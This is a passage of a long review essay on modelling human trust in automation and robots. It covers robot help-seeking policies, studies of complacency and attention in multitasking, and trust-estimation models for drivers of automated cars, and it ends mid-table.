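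It also makes the greedy robot a weaker comparison. With 69% reliance, attempting a hard object earned about 0.87 points on average, less than the 1 point for asking for help. A robot that asked for help with every hard object, without estimating trust or engagement, would have outscored the greedy robot with these supervisors by about 2 points per block, before counting any tracking points. The experiment did not include such a robot.

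The drop from 23 interruptions to 16 also does not show that supervisors became more willing to rely on the robot, because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts for them to interrupt. If supervisors still interrupted 31% of hard attempts, 16 interruptions would correspond to 52 attempts and 23 requests for help. Mangalindan and Srivastava do not report how often the robot asked, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from fewer attempts.

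### One point for the same work

Under this policy, the robot asks for help only because a request earns 1 point and an interruption earns 0, although the supervisor does the same joystick work in both cases.

If an interruption earned 1 point, as a request does, a hard attempt would be worth 1.25 when the supervisor relied on the robot and 1 when they interrupted, so it would never be worse than a request. The same would be true if interruptions and requests both earned 0. Ignoring small effects on tracking and later trust, the robot should then always try, and the planned policy would become the greedy one.

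In the single-task paper, Mangalindan and colleagues defend the same scoring as a way to discourage unnecessary interruptions. Because interrupting earns no points, supervisors should interrupt only when they expect the robot to fail. This is a reasonable instruction to give participants, but it does not show that an interruption is a full point worse for the team than a request.

Interruptions and requests differ when the supervisor has another job, because someone who interrupts has to leave the ball at once, while a request can wait. The tracking score already measures the resulting loss, which averages about 0.23 points with the slow ball and 0.39 with the normal one at the pass rates from the first experiment. If the collection task gave 1 point for human work in both cases, asking would be better only when the probability of reliance was below about 0.47 with the slow ball and 0.61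 with the normal one. For a supervisor with a trust of 7, engagement would have to fall below about 3 with the slow ball or 4.4 with the normal one, compared with 6.7 under the one-step rule for the original scoring. A request might have other benefits that the tracking score doesn't capture, such as letting the supervisor stop watching for trouble, but they would need to be measured before being given a value.

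Rescoring the evaluation has a much smaller effect. Giving 1 point for every interruption raises the greedy robot's average by 4.6 points and the other robot's by 3.2, so the gap narrows by only 1.4 points. The scoring is the only reason for the policy, but it accounts for only a small part of the measured gain. Most of that gain is explained by neither the policy nor the scoring.

### Later work on asking and trust repair

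The group's next experiment went back to two levels of trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people worked with simulated robots that delivered medicine in a hospital. In each of 60 trials, the participant either sent a robot on its own or drove it by remote control, and also did a counting task. The robots never asked for help. After a failure, they gave a short or long explanation, apologized and made a promise, or denied that they were at fault.

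Using data from 16 participants, the researchers estimated that trust that was high stayed high after a failure with probability 0.88 if the robot denied fault and 0.67 if it apologised and made a promise. Low trust recovered with probability 0.10 after a long explanation and 0.21 after a successful delivery. The differences between the messages are uncertain because the robots succeeded 75% of the time, which would have left only about 60 failures for each message even if participants had sent a robot on every trial. The researchers advise against denying fault when the robot was at fault.

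Higher trust did not mean better decisions in this experiment. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. With a 75% chance of success, sending the robot on its own was worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half the 30 points for driving it manually. Yet when trust was high, participants sent the robot on its own with probability 1.00 for simple deliveries and 0.91 for complex ones. Judged by the score, this was misuse, and a message that kept trust high would have prolonged it.

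The delivery study does not test the dual-task policy. Participants chose whether to send the robot before it set off, so they could not interrupt it, and the model has no state for engagement in the counting task. The researchers leave the design of a control policy to future work.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* also treats human help as equally valuable every time. In the grocery experiments, the robot would have counted the same 1 point for a request whether its supervisor was skilled or clumsy. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a robot that explores on its own. Its hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. The system learns to predict how the task will go with and without help, and uses this to decide when to ask.

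## How a competing task changes monitoring: experiments on multitasking

Supervisors who had to track a ball interrupted the grocery robot about half as often as supervisors with nothing else to do. If the difference is real, tracking the ball may have led them to trust the robot more, or it may have kept them from noticing when the robot was in trouble. Mangalindan and Srivastava cannot separate these explanations because they did not record where supervisors were looking. Researchers who study pilots have recorded where people look in flight simulations in which a person steers by hand while automation monitors the engines.

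### Failures that nobody catches

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of such a simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for engine malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

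After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine had changing reliability. When engine monitoring was the only task, participants detected the routine's failures very efficiently, regardless of how its reliability varied.

The failures were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other work and the automation behaved the same way for a long time. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning poor monitoring by someone who assumes the automation is working.

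Both groups had the same tracking and fuel tasks from the start, so a heavy workload cannot by itself explain why one group became worse at catching failures after 20 minutes. Tiredness would explain it only if automation with constant reliability is more tiring to supervise. Participants in the constant-reliability group probably learned something from the automation's behaviour that made them check it less. They may have come to trust it, or they may have fallen into a habit of looking elsewhere that no change in its behaviour interrupted.

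Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute complacency to how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one. People attend more to the manual tasks, which nobody else is doing. Trust can affect this division, but not when a person has only one display to watch.

### What a careful supervisor would miss

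A supervisor who misses a failure may still have been monitoring well. In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. In their view, people are complacent only if they check the automation less often than they should, given how often it fails and what else needs their attention.

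An example with invented numbers shows how serious this objection is. Suppose an operator can glance at the engine gauges every 10 seconds. There is a 10% chance that a malfunction has started since the last glance, and it can be corrected only within 10 seconds of starting. The automation deals with a fraction r of malfunctions. Catching one that it missed saves 20 points, and each glance costs c points in lost tracking. A glance is then worth making if

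0.1 × (1 − r) × 20 > c

Let c be 0.5. If the automation catches half of all malfunctions, a glance is worth 1 point on average, so the operator should keep glancing. If it catches 90%, a glance is worth only 0.2 points, so an optimal operator would never look at the gauges and would miss every failure. Without the tracking task, c is zero, and an optimal operator would keep glancing whenever the automation is less than perfect, as people did in the 1993 experiment when they had only one task.

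Trust and a second task affect different parts of this inequality. Operators have to estimate r, and those who trust the automation more will usually estimate it to be higher. A second task raises c. Either change can stop someone from glancing at the gauges, so an experimenter who counts only missed failures cannot tell which one was responsible.

The inequality also gives one reason to doubt that the participants in 1993 monitored optimally. Someone whose automation is always poor should check it at least as often as someone whose automation is poor only half the time. If the people with constantly poor automation caught fewer failures, they were probably checking too little. But detection rates are only indirect evidence of how often they looked, since people can look at a gauge and fail to notice what it shows.

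Eye tracking directly measures where people look. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The least reliable display made errors at six times the rate of the most reliable one, so participants were more likely to find an error when they looked at it. They nevertheless spent about the same amount of time looking at each display, and their detection of failures hardly differed between displays. They therefore looked too little at the least reliable display or too much at the most reliable one, whatever the right total amount of looking was. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because it shows people departing from the optimum without requiring an estimate of how much each glance takes away from other tasks. The answer would be stronger if participants clearly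 knew which display was the least reliable, since they could not favour it before identifying it.

The paper interprets the even spread as "system-wide trust", meaning that people have a single level of trust for all the displays. People would also look at the screens equally if they scanned them in a fixed order out of habit. Participants were worse at detecting failures when their workload was high, as both the trust and the attention explanations predict. They also overlooked the automation's misses (malfunctions it failed to detect) about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss does not draw attention, so people notice it only if they are already looking.

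People do respond to reliability in some experiments. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) compared automation that was 50% and 90% reliable over three 30-minute trials, and found that people monitored the more reliable automation less well. Trust appeared to make little difference. The inequality would predict this if participants had noticed how often the automation failed and adjusted their monitoring, without feeling much differently about the automation. A questionnaire may also be too crude to detect the change in trust that mattered.

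### Harder tracking, less looking, less trust

A more direct approach is to make the competing task harder and measure both gaze and trust. If busy people look away from automation because they trust it more, their trust should rise as they look at it less.

In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues, 2018), participants used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation. They kept a drifting target in place by hand while monitoring engine gauges with the help of a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. When the target needed more correction, participants spent less time looking at the part of the screen with the automated task and rated their trust in the signalling system lower, even though its reliability had not changed.

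This counts against the idea that a second task makes people rely more because they trust more. Distrust also went with less monitoring here, whereas Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less.

Karpinsky and colleagues also tested whether trust mediated the effect, with harder tracking lowering trust and lower trust then reducing looking. The statistics fitted this chain in their first experiment but not in their second. Neither experiment could establish the order of events, because the trust and gaze measures came from the same period of work. The opposite order is just as plausible, since people who have less time to look may see less of what the automation does well and so trust it less. According to a later paper from the same group, the researchers suggested something like this.

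In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) wondered whether earlier participants had neglected the automation because performing badly had no consequences. They told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but never carried out the threat. Each participant did one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking.

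*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, added a fuel task and varied how much priority participants gave to tracking. After practice, each participant received a personal tracking target. For one group, the target was one standard deviation better than their practice score, which made tracking the priority. For the other, it was one standard deviation worse. The researchers call this second condition "equal priority", but it in effect allowed participants to track worse than they had in practice.

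Both experiments used the same questionnaire. Five of its items ask how well the automation performs, each on a scale from 1 to 12, so the total runs from 5 to 60. The averages were:

| Experiment | Group | Trust, easy tracking | Trust, hard tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Risk | Threat of a repeat | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| Priority | Permission to track badly | 45.5 | 40.4 |
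| Priority | Tracking first | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Trust was lower during hard tracking than easy tracking in two groups, unchanged in one and higher in one. The later paper's summary reverses the result of the risk experiment, as if harder tracking lowered trust only when people felt at risk. One sentence in that paper also swaps the overall averages for easy and hard tracking, but its group averages make the direction clear.

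The evidence for these differences varies in strength. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it does not. A factor of 1 favours neither possibility, and by the convention these papers follow, anything below 3 is weak evidence. The best-supported change in the table is the fall of 5.1 points among people with permission to track badly, with a factor of 16.6. The rise of 3.3 points under threat, which gave the 2019 paper its title, has a factor of only 1.9. The fall of 3.5 points without the threat has a factor of 0.75, so on its own it is no evidence of an effect. The evidence that the threat changed the effect of hard tracking is somewhat stronger, with a factor of 4.6.

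The term "high-workload" in that title also overstates the workload. On a scale from 6 to 126, participants rated the workload of hard tracking at 51.7 and easy tracking at 49.8, and the data favoured no difference. In the priority experiment the ratings were 77 and 66, so participants did find hard tracking harder. That may be why the priority experiment agrees better with Karpinsky and colleagues than the risk experiment does.

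### Looking less without trusting more

The gaze measurements are more useful for choosing between the explanations. In the risk experiment, the time spent looking at the gauges did not differ clearly between conditions. Hard tracking only made participants somewhat more likely to move their eyes from the gauges back to the target (46% of eye movements against 41%). So the one group whose trust rose did not look at the automation measurably less. Its higher ratings may reflect a wish for the automation to work, since people under threat had more to lose if it failed.

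In the priority experiment, gaze changed clearly:

| | Share of time looking at the gauges | Response time to a real malfunction | Errors on real malfunctions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tracking | 13% | 2.8 s | 6% | 44.2 |
| Hard tracking | 11% | 3.3 s | 9% | 41.6 |
| Permission to track badly | 14% | 2.4 s | 3% | 43.0 |
| Tracking first | 10% | 3.8 s | 11% | 42.8 |

Telling participants to put tracking first affected monitoring more than making tracking harder did. Participants given that instruction looked at the gauges about 30% less, took over 50% longer to respond, and made over three times as many errors. Yet the two priority groups trusted the automation almost equally. In terms of the inequality, the instruction seems to have given participants more to lose by glancing at the gauges, without changing their trust. Each group had only 17 people in the analysis, so a moderate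 difference in trust could have gone undetected. But trust would have had to be much higher in the tracking-first group to explain the 30% drop in looking, and there is no sign that it was.

The same comparison counts against the suggestion that looking less makes people trust less. If it did, the tracking-first group should have had the lowest trust. Hard tracking also reduced looking, with no clear evidence that the reduction differed between the groups, but it lowered trust in only one of them. Trust may instead fall under load because false alarms interrupt people at a worse moment when tracking is hard, so they resent a signalling system that is wrong 30% of the time more than they would if tracking were easy. None of the three experiments tested this explanation. A second trust questionnaire in the priority experiment showed no clear effect of load or priority, so whether trust fell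 depends on how it was measured.

Looking away from the gauges was also riskier in the 1993 experiment than in the risk and priority experiments. In the later experiments, a warning light came on at every malfunction, and the automation's only errors were false alarms. Participants could ignore the gauges until the light turned red and then check whether the warning was true, so it made sense to look at the gauges less as long as they could still see the light. In 1993, participants who waited for a warning would have missed the failures that the automation did not signal. The grocery supervisors were closer to the 1993 situation, because a robot arm that is about to knock over a box gives no warning either.

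### Trust and gaze over several sessions

Harder tracking changes trust and gaze within an hour, and *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) followed both for longer. Seventy-five participants completed three sessions of tracking and engine monitoring with a signalling system that was again right 70% of the time. Over the sessions, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less and less. Describing the system as automation or as an autonomous agent made no difference.

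This time the trust explanation fits the direction of the change. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure helps people calibrate their trust to what a system can do, but a rise in trust improves calibration only if trust started too low. Rising trust also may not have caused the decline in looking, because participants would have become quicker at reading the gauges with practice and needed less time for them even if their trust had stayed the same.

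A better test is whether the people whose trust grows most also stop watching. Chouchane and colleagues (2026), in *Trust rises, attention falls*, report something close to this for 55 drivers in an automated car, where a greater rise in trust was associated with more mind-wandering. This correlation could also arise because drivers whose minds wander miss the car's mistakes and so trust it more.

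How people move their eyes between displays may matter as well as how long they look. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed data from one of the Sato experiments using a measure of how unpredictable the next look is. If someone's eyes always go from the gauges to the tracking task, the next look is certain and the entropy is 0. If they are equally likely to go to the tracking task or the fuel display, the entropy is 1 bit. The full measure averages this over all the displays, according to how often the eyes are on each:

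entropy = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the share of looks at display i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next look goes from i to j. People who trusted the automation's performance more had less predictable eye movements. This correlation is equally consistent with two explanations. Trust may free people from a strict routine of checking, or some participants may have found the tracking easier, which let them look around more freely and made them view the automation more favourably.

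### Mental load in work with robots

Few experiments with robots have varied a second task. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, trust rose with load, but the load came from the shared job itself. The 54 participants took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks into a pyramid, at three levels of difficulty. Before each of the robot's turns, they could let it continue, or take control and give up any reward for that step. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost everything they had earned in that session.

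Participants also earned substantially more with the robot in the high-load version, which gave them a good reason to trust it regardless of mental load. Part of the evidence for higher trust comes from a dictator game, which in its standard form lets one player divide a sum of money while the other has no say. A generous share could express gratitude as easily as trust. The result therefore does not show that being busy makes people trust a robot.

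The same paper reviews earlier studies in which people under high load relied more on a robot or computer that was advising them, whether or not they believed its advice. Their reliance changed without a matching change in trust. According to the review, load more often lowers trust when people supervise a robot, although some studies found no such effect.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction* (Garcia Cardenas and Tapus, 2025) also reports lower trust together with higher mental load when people driving a robot by remote control had limited feedback about what it was doing. Poor feedback can lower trust directly, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop in trust was due to mental load.

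### Predictions that separate trust from attention

The two explanations disagree about what should happen when only one side of the inequality changes:

| Change | If busy people look away because they trust more | If they look away because looking costs more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking gets harder | Looking falls and trust rises | Looking falls, whatever happens to trust | Looking and trust both fell in 2018 and 2022; no clear change in looking in the risk experiment |
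| Instructions put tracking first | Looking falls only if trust rises | Looking falls | Looking fell, with no sign of higher trust |
| The other tasks disappear | People who trust the automation still look away | Everyone watches | People caught failures very efficiently, at any reliability |
| The workload stays the same for a long time | Looking falls as trust grows | Looking stays the same | Looking fell and trust grew |

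The first three rows support an explanation based on attention, because a harder or more important second task makes people look at the automation less even though they trust it no more, and often less. The last row and the 20-minute delay in the 1993 study suggest that experience with the automation also matters when people have another task. It is still unclear whether experience works through trust, a better estimate of the failure rate, or habit.

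Comparing interruptions of the grocery robot at the two ball speeds would also help to separate trust from attention. Trust in the linear model has a half-life of about eight trials, so it changes too slowly to follow a ball speed that varies randomly between trials. If supervisors interrupted fewer attempts when the ball was faster, the cause would have to be something that changes more quickly than trust, such as attention. An eye-tracker would show whether they had been looking at the robot.

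## Drivers supervising automated cars

Eye-trackers are common in research on automated cars, and some researchers use gaze to estimate trust. They assume that a driver who trusts the car will spend less time watching the road. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) built a Kalman filter on this assumption. Jeevanandam and Jain, who list that model among the forerunners of their own, instead model trust together with perceived risk and mental workload, and relate all three to when drivers switch the automation on and off. Both groups used driving simulators with Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over.

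### Gaze as evidence of trust

In the experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 80 people aged 18 to 51 drove a straight route and a curvy one, each for 10 to 15 minutes. While the car drove itself, they searched a second screen for the letter Q among many Os and earned a point for each Q. Occasionally, an abandoned vehicle blocked the road. The car could not steer around the vehicle, so it warned the driver to take over. If the driver did not react, the car braked by itself and the driver lost 5 points.

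Each route had 12 events. For some participants, all 12 were true alarms. The others experienced four errors per route, which were all false alarms (a warning with no obstacle), all misses (an obstacle with no warning) or two of each. After every event, participants reported on a five-step scale whether their trust had fallen, risen or stayed the same. A questionnaire at the end of the route measured their final trust on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted each step of reported change as 3 points and worked backwards from the final score to reconstruct trust after each event.

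The trust equation has the familiar linear form:

next trust = 0.981 × present trust + push for the event + process noise

| Event | Push (standard error) | Next trust, starting from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | 3.36 (0.29) | 72.0 |
| False alarm | −0.61 (0.32) | 68.1 |
| Miss | −1.30 (0.31) | 67.4 |

The resting levels, about 176, −32 and −68, are all outside the scale, so a true alarm raises trust and an error lowers it whatever the driver's initial trust. One true alarm roughly makes up for one false alarm, whereas the grocery robot needed about four successes to make up for a failure. The difference between false alarms and misses is too small, relative to the standard errors, to establish that misses lower trust more.

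A persistence of 0.981 gives a half-life of about 36 events, or three whole routes. Part of this persistence comes from how the researchers measured trust. A participant who answers "no change" after every event has a persistence of exactly 1, because the method adds nothing to the previous value. The grocery supervisors instead gave a fresh rating each time, so their ratings could drift back towards their usual level without their noticing. The size of the pushes also depends on counting each step as 3 points. The researchers found similar results with values between 1 and 3, but a value of 1 would make every reconstructed change a third as large.

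The second half of the model links trust to three measurements, each taken over the interval between one event and the next:

| Measurement | Change for 10 more points of trust | Standard deviation of the noise | Prediction at a trust of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the search task | 6.9 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points | 48% |
| Share of time using the automation | 9.1 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points | 64% |
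| Points per second on the search task | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.31 |

### The Kalman filter step by step

The filter keeps an estimate of trust and a variance that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose it has been running for a while, the estimate is 70 and the variance is 3.8. With the fitted coefficients, the next cycle goes as follows:

1. The filter predicts the measurements. At a trust of 70, the driver should have looked at the search task 48% of the time.
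2. It compares the predictions with the actual measurements. Say the driver looked at the search task 62% of the time, while the other two measurements were as predicted. The gap is 14 percentage points.
3. It corrects the estimate. A measurement has more influence if it depends strongly on trust, has little noise, or arrives when the filter is uncertain. Here each extra percentage point of looking is worth about 0.19 points of trust, so the estimate rises by 2.6 to 72.6.
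4. It lowers the variance from 3.8 to 2.7, since it now has more information.
5. It moves the estimate forward in time. If the car has just missed an obstacle, the new estimate is 0.981 × 72.6 − 1.30 = 69.9. The variance shrinks slightly with the persistence and then grows by the process noise, to 0.96 × 2.7 + 1.24 = 3.8, and the cycle starts again.

In this example, the driver has seen the car fail, but the estimate hardly changes because the driver's gaze raised it about as much as the failure lowered it.

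Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to 76 participants and tested the filter on the other four, one from each condition. Over the eight routes these four drove, the typical error ranged from 2.7 to 20.7 points and averaged 12.5. These errors are much larger than the typical error of about 1.6 points that a variance of 2.7 implies.

The researchers say that the filter used average coefficients, which suited some drivers better than others, and that 12 events were too few for its estimate to reach one participant's actual level of trust. More events would probably not have helped. With the published noise values, an initial error of 20 points should shrink to less than 1 point by the twelfth event. If the estimate is still far off by then, the filter must be settling on the wrong level of trust because of how the driver behaves.

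The model's figures suggest that trust can account for only about a tenth of the variance in participants' gaze. Participants' use of the automation had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In the model, 10 points of trust change usage by 9.1 percentage points, so trust probably varied by no more than about 9 points. That would change gaze by about 6 percentage points, but gaze had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The filter nevertheless treats gaze as accurate to within about 3 percentage points, probably because the researchers gave each participant a personal offset when fitting the model, to absorb lasting habits. The filter has no such offset for a new driver, so it overestimates the trust of someone who simply likes looking at screens.

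The three measurements also overlap. Drivers had to look at the screen to find letters, and the rules forbade searching while driving manually, so a driver who used the automation more had more time to look and to score. The filter treats the measurements as independent, so it counts some of the same evidence more than once.

The time drivers spend steering round obstacles affects how much they look at the search task, how much they use the automation and how well they score. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues describe one participant who reported less trust after a false alarm, but all three measures then rose and the filter raised its estimate of trust. The researchers call this behaviour counterintuitive and count such cases in favour of their measurements. A simpler explanation is that a false alarm leaves the driver with no obstacle to steer round, and so more time for the search task.

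Outside the simulator, gaze also depends on what else the driver is doing. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), drivers kept their eyes on the road when they had no other task. When they had one, the kind of task affected both their behaviour and how fast they responded to a request to take over. Most looked up as the car approached a curve, whatever they had been doing. The researchers interpret this as concern about how the car would handle the curve, so gaze may well contain some information about trust. But a filter fitted to drivers searching for letters would probably wrongly estimate a loss of trust when a driver put down a phone.

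The same objection applies to physiological measures. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) uses them to predict trust, but researchers have also used physiological features to predict when drivers become tired.

### A tired driver who does not trust the car

When a driver is tired, a model that treats gaze as evidence of trust would give different results from one that has a separate state for engagement. For example, a driver whose trust stays at 40 might be too tired to drive and so leave the automation on 73% of the time, about the average in the experiment. Watching the road also takes effort, so they might spend 65% of the time staring at the search task but find only 0.20 letters per second.

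In the model by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, that much looking implies a trust of 95, that much use of the automation implies 80, and the low score implies 46. Weighted by their precision, the three imply about 83. Even if the filter starts at the correct value of 40, its estimate rises to 53, 62 and 68 over the next three intervals, ignoring the effects of the alarms.

A model that uses gaze to measure engagement would attribute where the driver looks to engagement. It would estimate trust from the car's successes and errors and from any ratings, and that estimate would stay near 40. Continued use of the automation would not raise the estimate much either, because an absorbed or exhausted driver is likely to leave the automation on regardless of trust.

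The two estimates would lead the car to respond differently. If it estimates the driver's trust at 83, it might try to lower that trust, for example by pointing out its own mistakes, even though this driver already doubts the car. If it estimates that the driver has low trust and is paying little attention to the road, it would do better to warn the driver earlier or suggest a break.

The effect of adding an engagement state would depend on how the model measures engagement. Mangalindan and Srivastava inferred it from performance on the second task. By that measure, the tired driver's poor score would indicate low engagement in that task, and so close attention to the road, when the driver is actually paying little attention to it. Measuring gaze would avoid this mistake, but it would not show whether someone who is looking at the road is taking anything in.

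Data from Azevedo-Sa and colleagues could help choose between the two models. Participants often reported no change in trust from one event to the next. If their gaze varied widely even then, something other than trust must have changed it.

### Trust, perceived risk and workload

Jeevanandam and Jain do not use gaze in their 2025 model, although their participants wore eye-tracking glasses. They model three states, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and each with its own equation:

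next trust = a × present trust + b × task complexity + c

next perceived risk = a × present perceived risk + b × task complexity + c

next workload = a × present workload + b × task complexity + c

The coefficients a, b and c are different in each equation. A step lasts one second. Task complexity is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 otherwise. The driver uses the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

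- trust is above the driver's trust threshold
- perceived risk is below the driver's risk threshold
- workload is above the driver's workload threshold

Nine coefficients and three thresholds make 12 parameters for each driver. The workload condition makes sense if busy drivers hand over the driving.

Perceived risk is separate from trust because a driver can think well of the car and still find the road dangerous. The model allows the two to have different effects. Suppose for trust a = 0.99, b = −0.002 and c = 0.007. These invented values give a resting level of 0.7 on an ordinary road and 0.5 in a construction zone. If the driver's trust threshold is 0.6 and the other two conditions do not hold, they switch the automation off 69 seconds after entering the zone. If the zone lasts 100 seconds, trust falls to 0.57 by the end, and the driver switches the automation back on about 24 seconds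 after leaving it. But if perceived risk stays below its threshold throughout, they never switch the automation off, however far trust falls.

Gao and Lee's operators switched to manual control at one level of preference and back to automation at another. Here, each state has a single threshold for both directions, so a driver whose trust fluctuates around 0.6 would switch back and forth unless another condition kept the automation on.

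These equations have no term for what the automation does, unlike the trust equations for the grocery robot and the warning system, so in the model a construction zone has the same effect on trust whether the car drives through it smoothly or badly. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 took part, each in a single continuous drive. In the construction zones, the car had to merge into the left lane and pass animated workers. Participants could switch the automation on or off at any time and had no second task.

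The simulation paused at some red lights and stop signs so participants could rate their trust, their workload and the current risk of an accident. This avoids distracting people while they drive, but someone stopped at a red light may feel less at risk than they did among the workers a minute earlier. The model has to infer the states between stops from its equations.

### How well the threshold model fits

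Jeevanandam and Jain estimated each driver's parameters separately. For each state, the fitting procedure starts from one rating, runs the equation second by second until the next rating, measures the error, and restarts from the new rating. It chooses the a, b and c that minimize these errors. A second search then finds the three thresholds that correctly reproduce the driver's use of the automation for the largest number of seconds.

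The researchers considered a model good if its typical error was no more than 0.1 for all three states and it correctly predicted use of the automation more than 80% of the time. Nine drivers' models met the error criterion and 13 met the prediction criterion, but only seven met both.

A driver's model could meet the 80% criterion without predicting any switch between modes. For three of the 13 drivers whose models met it, no predicted state crossed its threshold, so the model predicted that the driver would stay in one mode for the whole drive. The prediction was entirely correct for two of these drivers, so they never switched. The third switched at least once, but the model was still correct 90% of the time because the driver spent most of the drive in the predicted mode. Comparing every model with the rule "this driver never switches" would have shown how much the thresholds add.

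The model's error for a state may be small only because the driver's ratings hardly changed. For one driver, the error for perceived risk was exactly zero, most likely because that driver gave the same rating every time.

The thresholds that drivers crossed in the models' predictions were:

| Thresholds crossed | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 |
| Perceived risk only | 3 |
| Trust and perceived risk | 2 |
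| Trust and workload | 1 |
| None | 4 |

Workload mattered for only one driver. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that watching the automation, with no second task, created too little workload to affect the decision. That is plausible, and it means the experiment does not rule out a larger role for workload when drivers are busy.

The evidence for that one driver is also weak. For the seven drivers with good models, Jeevanandam and Jain refitted the parameters to the first half of the drive and used them to predict the second. The driver whose workload had mattered reported no change in workload during the first half, so the refitted model could not predict the later changes. It predicted that driver's use of the automation correctly only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

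Of the models for the other six drivers, four were correct more than 80% of the time, one 67% of the time and one only 36%. Only one of the seven models met both of the original criteria. In the most encouraging case, seven ratings and about five minutes of driving were enough to predict all three of the driver's takeovers in the second half.

Among the nine drivers whose states the model fitted well, trust typically had the longest memory and perceived risk the shortest. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. Jeevanandam and Jain also found that c was usually positive, and conclude from this that all three states rose steadily over time. This does not follow, because a state can fall even when c is positive, just as trust can fall despite a positive push. In the example above, c is 0.007 and trust on an ordinary road approaches 0.7, so a driver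 whose trust starts at 0.9 will trust the car less over time.

### Sets of possible states

After fitting the equations, researchers still have to estimate a driver's state between ratings. A Kalman filter requires the variance of each kind of noise, which is hard to learn from one person's few ratings. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, assume only that each error has a maximum size. Their estimator returns the set of all states consistent with the observations, without assigning them probabilities.

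For a single state, the set is usually an interval. This example uses the earlier trust equation on an ordinary road and assumes that random influences change trust by at most 0.002 per second and that a rating is off by at most 0.05. If the driver gives a rating of 0.70, trust is between 0.65 and 0.75. After a minute without further information, the interval widens to between 0.58 and 0.82. If the driver then switches the automation off, and does this only when their trust is below 0.65, the interval narrows to between 0.58 and 0.65.

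Suppose the next rating is 0.40, which puts trust between 0.35 and 0.45. This range does not overlap with 0.58 to 0.65, so no level of trust fits all the observations. Some assumption must be wrong, and the estimator refits the whole model at the next rating. A particle filter would usually still return an estimate here, without any clear sign that the model had failed.

Jeevanandam and Jain set the error limits to the smallest values that can account for every rating in the first part of the drive. They also replace the three thresholds with a decision tree that can split the range of possible states at most twice. One driver's tree predicts use of the automation when perceived risk is below 0.3 *and* trust is above 0.65. The 2025 model could not represent this combination, because any one of its conditions was enough.

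Twenty people drove the same kind of route in the simulator. Jeevanandam and Jain excluded two who crashed and three whose data gave the tree nothing to learn from because they did not switch modes during the first part of the drive. They say that 15 drivers remained, but their results list only 14.

An estimate is a set of possible states, and it counts as consistent if it overlaps with the range of states implied by the driver's next rating. At least 75% of estimates were consistent for 11 drivers, including four with 100%, and between 50% and 67% were consistent for the other three. Drivers probably gave only a few ratings in the second part, so the difference between 75% and 100% may be a single rating. In theory, the estimate always contains the true state if the limits on the errors are correct. For 10 of the 14 drivers, at least one rating contradicted the estimate, so the limits were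 too narrow or the rest of the model was wrong.

Consistency also means little if the set is very large, because a set that contains every possible state would always be consistent. Two of the four drivers with 100% consistency had sets that covered more than a third of the possible states on average. The best result was for the driver with the tree described above, who had 100% consistency with a set that covered only 0.4% of the possible combinations of trust and perceived risk, the area of a square about 6.5 points wide on scales from 0 to 100.

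### Predicting reliance up to a minute ahead

Jeevanandam and Jain used the sets to predict whether each driver would be using the automation 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds later. They compared these predictions with those of a particle filter and an open-loop prediction, which runs the equations forward from the start of the second part and ignores everything the driver does afterwards. Each method's score is the probability that it gave a higher chance of reliance to a randomly chosen second when the automation was on than to one when it was off. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

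| Seconds ahead | Open loop, mean (median) | Particle filter, mean (median) | Sets, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
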